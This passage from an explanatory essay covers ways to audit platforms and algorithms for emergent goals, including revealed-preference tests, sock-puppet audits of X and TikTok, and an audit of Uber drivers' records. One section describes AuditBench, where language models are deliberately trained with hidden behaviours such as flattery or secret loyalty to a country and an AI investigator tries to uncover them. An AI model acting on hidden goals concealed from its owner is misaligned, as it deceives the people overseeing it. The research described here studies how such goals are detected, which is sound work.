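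The assumption still has consequences that economists can test. For a single shopper, the price of bread has the same effect on purchases of milk as the price of milk has on purchases of bread, once economists adjust for the change in what the shopper can afford. In 1998, Browning and Chiappori showed that a couple can depart from this symmetry, but their matrix of price effects must still be the sum of a symmetric matrix and a matrix of rank one. The rank-one part arises because prices can change whose wishes count for more.

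Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007), in *The Collective Model of Household Consumption*, developed a version that works like Afriat's test and needs only prices and total purchases, so the auditor doesn't have to know who consumed what. Cherchye and colleagues (2008) extended it to more general preferences in *An Afriat Theorem for the Collective Model of Household Consumption*. They note that a record can contradict the model only if it covers at least three goods and three observations.

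To see how three can be enough, suppose the riders' café adds fruit. Each week, a different item costs €5 and the other two cost €1. The riders always buy five of the expensive item and one of each of the other two, for €27. At that week's prices, either of the other weeks' baskets would have cost €11.

In each of any two weeks, the riders could easily have afforded the other week's basket, so at least one of them must have preferred what they actually got. It can't be the same rider both times, so the two riders rank the weeks in opposite orders, and the same week is therefore in the middle for both. In that week, one rider would rather have had their share of a second week's basket, and the other their share of the third week's. Both baskets together would have cost only €22, so the riders could have bought both and each been better off. An efficient pair would therefore not have shopped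 this way.

The test has limits. Cherchye and colleagues show that a finite record can't establish whether members share what the group buys or consume it separately, or whether one member's consumption helps or harms the other. A record of deliveries in only two districts could never contradict the model. The test should also lose power as groups grow, because a thousand riders who each had different tastes could produce almost any pattern efficiently.

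Economists can also compare people inside and outside a group, as in the fifth step of the audit. *It's complicated* (2026) uses Chiappori's model to test whether people's preferences are the same when they are single as when they are in a couple. Someone auditing a platform could similarly ask whether riders who work for themselves want the same things as riders who work through the app.

### Radar, drones and coordination

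Engineers have turned the household test into a way of detecting coordination among machines. *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025) starts with the example of a radar operator who watches several drones and wants to know whether they are working together. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an objective from behaviour, which reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, where the objective is given and the behaviour is learned.

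The radar's signal plays the role of prices because it determines how much each manoeuvre adds to a drone's detectability, and the manoeuvres play the role of purchases. A coordinated group maximises a weighted sum of its members' objectives while keeping its total detectability below a limit. The analyst checks a set of inequalities like Afriat's for each drone. If the inequalities have a solution, the analyst can construct an objective for each drone and use these objectives to predict how the group would respond to a new signal.

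Measurements are never exact, so Snow and Krishnamurthy also calculate the smallest adjustment that would make the inequalities hold. They then simulate measurement noise many times to see how large an adjustment it could require by itself. An analyst who sets the threshold at 5% will wrongly declare a coordinated group uncoordinated at most 5% of the time.

This guarantee suits a radar operator worried about missing a coordinated attack. It is less useful to someone accusing landlords or riders of acting together, because it doesn't limit how often an uncoordinated group passes the test. Such a group can pass easily, since each inequality contains only one member's data. Two strangers who spend their own money sensibly will satisfy all the inequalities, just as the coffee drinker and the pastry eater do. A pass shows only that the record is compatible with coordination, so evidence that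 people or machines actually coordinated has to come from elsewhere.

The result also depends on whether the members' weights are allowed to change. Snow and Krishnamurthy write them as fixed, while *Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (2022) lets them differ between observations. The two riders' purchases fit only the second definition, because their budgets changed.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes one test for Pareto-efficient coordination and another for a Nash equilibrium in a potential game. An auditor could run both on the same record. The results would be informative wherever coordination and equilibrium lead to different behaviour, as on the street with two apartment buildings, where competing landlords charge $333 and a single owner would charge $500.

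### Inspecting the coordinator

If the coordinator is a language model, auditors can also examine it directly for goals that its owner doesn't know about. It is hard to judge how well such examinations work, because usually nobody knows for certain what goals a model has. *AuditBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using 56 models, each deliberately trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country.

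An AI investigator then questions each model over many turns, using whichever tools the researchers give it, and states what it thinks the hidden behaviour is. It succeeded most often with tools that helped it question the model from the outside in a structured way, which is encouraging for auditors without access to a model's internals. But an implanted behaviour may be easier to find than one that developed by accident, and the investigator knew there was something to find.

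The owner of a shop like Andon Market could use this kind of audit to learn, before opening day, whether the model tends to put pleasing people ahead of profit. But the audit could easily miss an emergent objective, because it examines one model without the people that model coordinates. Testing the critic alone would likewise miss the actor-critic program's pursuit of reward.

Inspecting the coordinating AI can still rule out some explanations. If its code contains a term that penalises deliveries outside the centre, the auditor has found an explicitly programmed objective and can ask who added it.

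### Test accounts

Outsiders can study a platform without its permission by creating accounts, which researchers call sock puppets, and recording what the platform shows them. According to *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), which audits advertising on TikTok, researchers start with a question, design user profiles and sequences of actions to answer it, and then analyse what the platform delivers. The paper also identifies common weaknesses in this research, which mostly covers a few platforms, Western countries and the English language, and uses very simple user profiles.

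*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) tried to make the invented users more realistic. The researchers wrote 14 personas based on census data and a survey of political types. A language model played each persona on X and decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. They deployed 1,120 accounts and collected more than 200,000 views of posts in the weeks after the 2024 US election.

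Their design separates the platform's response to who users are from its response to what users do. Accounts with the same persona behave by the same rules, but some show the platform a different age, gender or location. The effect of such a signal is

E[*Y* | new signal, same persona] − E[*Y* | original signal, same persona],

where *Y* is, for example, the share of toxic posts in the feed. Averaged over all personas, changing these signals had little effect. Individual personas showed about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce, which suggests that the platform does respond to the signals, but also that about half of these individual results are flukes.

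The comparison between feeds gave clearer results. X's algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning content than the chronological one. It promoted right-leaning posts to both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, and showed right-leaning accounts fewer left-leaning posts. In the earlier experiment on real users, the algorithm also boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones.

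Test accounts could also help explain the tilt. Researchers could program some accounts to ignore every right-leaning post. A feed that promotes such posts only because the user engages with them should soon show fewer, while a feed with a built-in preference should keep showing them. The test would be imperfect because a feed may also keep showing these posts if they are popular with other users.

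Auditors can run a similar test with a platform's own controls. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) uses test accounts to study TikTok features such as the "Not Interested" button, which many users suspect does little. If a feed dropped the videos a user had rejected but kept showing the same material in other ways, this would suggest that it had an objective that conflicted with the user's request. If the material simply disappeared, the feed had probably shown it only because the user seemed to like it. The paper also points out that an audit may detect a change much smaller than users expect from pressing the button.

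All these studies look at how the coordinator treats one account at a time. Morosini and colleagues kept their accounts from posting anything to avoid affecting other users, so their audit can't capture how a crowd changes what it writes in response to the feed, or how the feed then adapts to those changes.

### Records from 258 Uber drivers

Participants can also give auditors their own data. People in the UK and the EU have a legal right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used this right to audit Uber in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. Working with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit for gig workers, they collected records of more than 1.5 million trips that 258 British drivers made between 2016 and 2024.

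Until Uber introduced dynamic pricing in the UK in 2023, it kept a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. Afterwards, the passenger's price and the driver's pay varied independently, and drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid. Uber said its share had remained stable, and in the records, it still averaged 25%. But the median was 29%, and Uber's surplus over drivers' pay rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 for every hour on a trip.

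These figures are compatible because Uber took a larger share of the fare on expensive trips. If it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share per trip is 25%, but it receives £17 of the £50 total, or 34%. An auditor who checked only whether the average share changed would have missed the larger share on expensive trips.

The choice of measure also affects how much worse off drivers seem to be. If working time includes only driving to passengers and carrying them, as Uber prefers, hourly pay after inflation fell by 3% in the year after the change. If it also includes waiting for a request, as an employment tribunal ruled, pay fell by 14%, because drivers spent more time waiting. Binns and colleagues developed their measures with drivers, who considered the second figure the real one.

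The audit also found that pay had become harder to predict. A statistical model trained on trips from 2021 predicted pay in 2022 well, but a model trained on 2022 failed completely for 2023. However, a model trained on 2017 trips predicted 2023 quite well, which weakens this evidence. Something unusual in the 2022 records may have contributed to the failure, since Uber changed the meaning of a data field that year. The change also prevented Binns and colleagues from calculating Uber's share of fares for the period between February 2022 and the start of dynamic pricing.

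None of this establishes what the pricing software was maximising. Software that charges passengers as much as they will pay and pays drivers as little as they will accept would be expected to produce this pattern, but demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed. Binns and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay. Their volunteers were also a tiny part of Uber's 100,000 British drivers, and drivers with complaints may have been more likely to sign up.

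Uber's staggered launch of dynamic pricing could have served as the experiment in step 3. Dynamic pricing reached London first and the rest of the country by that summer, so researchers could have compared cities that had it with cities that didn't yet. But Uber never announced the exact dates for each region.

### Access under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some rights to examine the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Three of its articles matter most here:

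- Article 34 requires these companies to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that their services create, including risks to elections, fundamental rights and mental well-being. The assessment must cover their recommender systems.
- Article 37 requires them to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they comply with the act.
- Article 40 lets regulators demand data, and gives researchers access to public data and, after vetting, to internal data for studying systemic risks.

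An Article 34 assessment could in principle describe an emergent objective, because it covers a service's effects as well as its code. But the company writes the assessment itself, and the auditor checks whether the company met its duties, which is easier than identifying an objective that emerges from users and a feed together. *The DSA's Blind Spot* suggests using test accounts to check these audit reports independently.

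The strongest of these rights, which lets vetted researchers apply for internal data, has been available only since late October 2025. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including failing to give researchers the access to public data they were entitled to.

The data a platform provides may not match what users saw. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compares posts shown to test accounts on TikTok and Instagram with what the platforms' research interfaces later returned. The researchers recorded TikTok posts before the 2024 US election and queried the interface between March and June 2025. By then, users or moderators could have removed some of the posts. An auditor who wants to know what a feed showed during a campaign therefore has to start recording before the campaign ends.

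A courier company in a single city is far too small for these rules. The Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps, would help its riders more. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) explain that platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and that only a human may suspend or dismiss them. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing these systems. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers can have a human review significant decisions and can contest those that affect their working conditions.

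The duty to consult could help auditors, perhaps more than intended. If representatives know when a new version of the software starts, they can compare the weeks before and after, which the audit of Uber couldn't do precisely. But the riders would still have no power to run their own experiment.

All but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law, as Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The tags on Haász's article *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) list Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. Simet and Bacciarelli, who want governments to act faster, counted eight countries that hadn't published a draft, including Germany and Denmark.

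Courts and regulators have meanwhile relied on older laws. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts if they missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

The Deliveroo case shows how a rule can work against collective action without mentioning it. The court could protect the riders without deciding whether discouraging strikes was a goal. To find out, an auditor could have excused strikers' absences and checked whether they got their shifts back. If they did, the penalty had been a side effect of a rule about attendance. If the system or its managers found another reason to withhold the shifts, discouraging strikes was probably a goal.

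### An audit of the courier platform

Suppose the outer district once had 20% of the courier platform's deliveries and now has 8%. The auditor starts with four explanations and asks what each predicts if the city pays riders for the empty ride back:

| Explanation | Predicted share of deliveries |
|---|---|
| Riders avoid unpaid return trips | Rises to about 20% and stays there |
| Residents have lost interest in ordering | Stays at about 8% |
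| The company wants to leave the district | Stays low, because managers take other steps |
| The platform as a whole concentrates trade in the centre | Rises at first, then falls again by another route |

The second and third explanations lead to nearly the same prediction, so the auditor needs other evidence to tell them apart. Offering residents free-delivery vouchers would show whether they still want to order. Emails and budgets might show what the managers intended.

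The auditor also wants to know whether any relapse depends on the software. The company could therefore run four periods of 16 weeks in random order, with the return trip paid or unpaid and the software either frozen or retrained every week. The first four weeks of each period don't count, because riders need time to adjust. Imagine these results:

| | Software frozen | Software retrained every week |
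|---|---|---|
| Return trip unpaid | 8% | 8% |
| Return trip paid | 19% | 9% |

Riders clearly respond to the payment and residents still want to order, but the recovery disappears when the software retrains. The auditor finds in the records that each new version quotes longer waits in the outer district, which puts customers off.

The software might do this by itself or in response to the riders. To find out, the auditor retrains it on records from before the payment began. If the quoted waits stay short, the problem depends on both the software and the riders. For example, some riders may accept outer orders to collect the payment and then cancel, and the software may learn from the cancellations that deliveries there are slow.

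One relapse is weak evidence of a goal, because it could be a second side effect. The auditor should block the new route too, by paying only for completed deliveries, and check whether the district empties in a third way. Suppose the chance of a relapse after each repair is 80% if the platform is working towards concentrating trade and 20% if it isn't. Each relapse then multiplies the odds that the platform has this goal by four. An auditor who started at 2% would reach about 8% after one relapse and 57% after three.

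An outside auditor could do part of this without the company's permission. The city can pay for return trips, riders can donate their records, and test customers can note the quoted waits. Only the company can freeze the software or retrain it on old data. A court settlement could require it to do so, as RealPage's settlement requires that company to accept a monitor.

### Finding no emergent objective

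The audit might instead show the district recovering to 20% and staying there, whether or not the software retrains. The decline would then have been a by-product of unpaid return trips. To report that there is no emergent objective, the auditor would have to show three things.

The auditor must compare enough weeks to get a precise result. If the district's share typically varies by 3 percentage points from week to week, comparing 12 weeks with retraining to 12 weeks without gives a margin of error of about 2.4 points. That rules out retraining cancelling more than a fifth of the 12-point recovery. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 70 weeks of each, and more if bad weeks tend to follow one another.

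The platform must also have been able to pursue the goal during the test. If the company had fixed the quoted waits and forbidden cancellations, the district might have recovered only because both ways of pursuing the goal were blocked. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that addresses this problem for single systems. It first estimates what a system can do in controlled settings, then measures how much of that ability the system uses for a given goal. For the courier platform, the auditor could check that ordinary software updates and riders' choices were able to change the district's share by several points in either direction.

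Finally, the simpler explanation must predict the results at least as well as the suspected goal does, including the results of changes the auditor makes only after writing the prediction down. If unpaid return trips explain the decline, a bridge that shortens the ride back should help the district even without the city's payment.

Such a finding would cover only the objectives on the auditor's list. The riders would still jointly maximise the formula *F*, because it follows directly from what they earn in each district. The auditor can report that, within a stated margin, nothing beyond pay and the cost formula was keeping deliveries out of the outer district. The finding would also apply only to the platform as tested. If the company later replaced its dispatch software with a language model, or let riders use AI assistants to choose their orders, the auditor would have to run the tests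 again.
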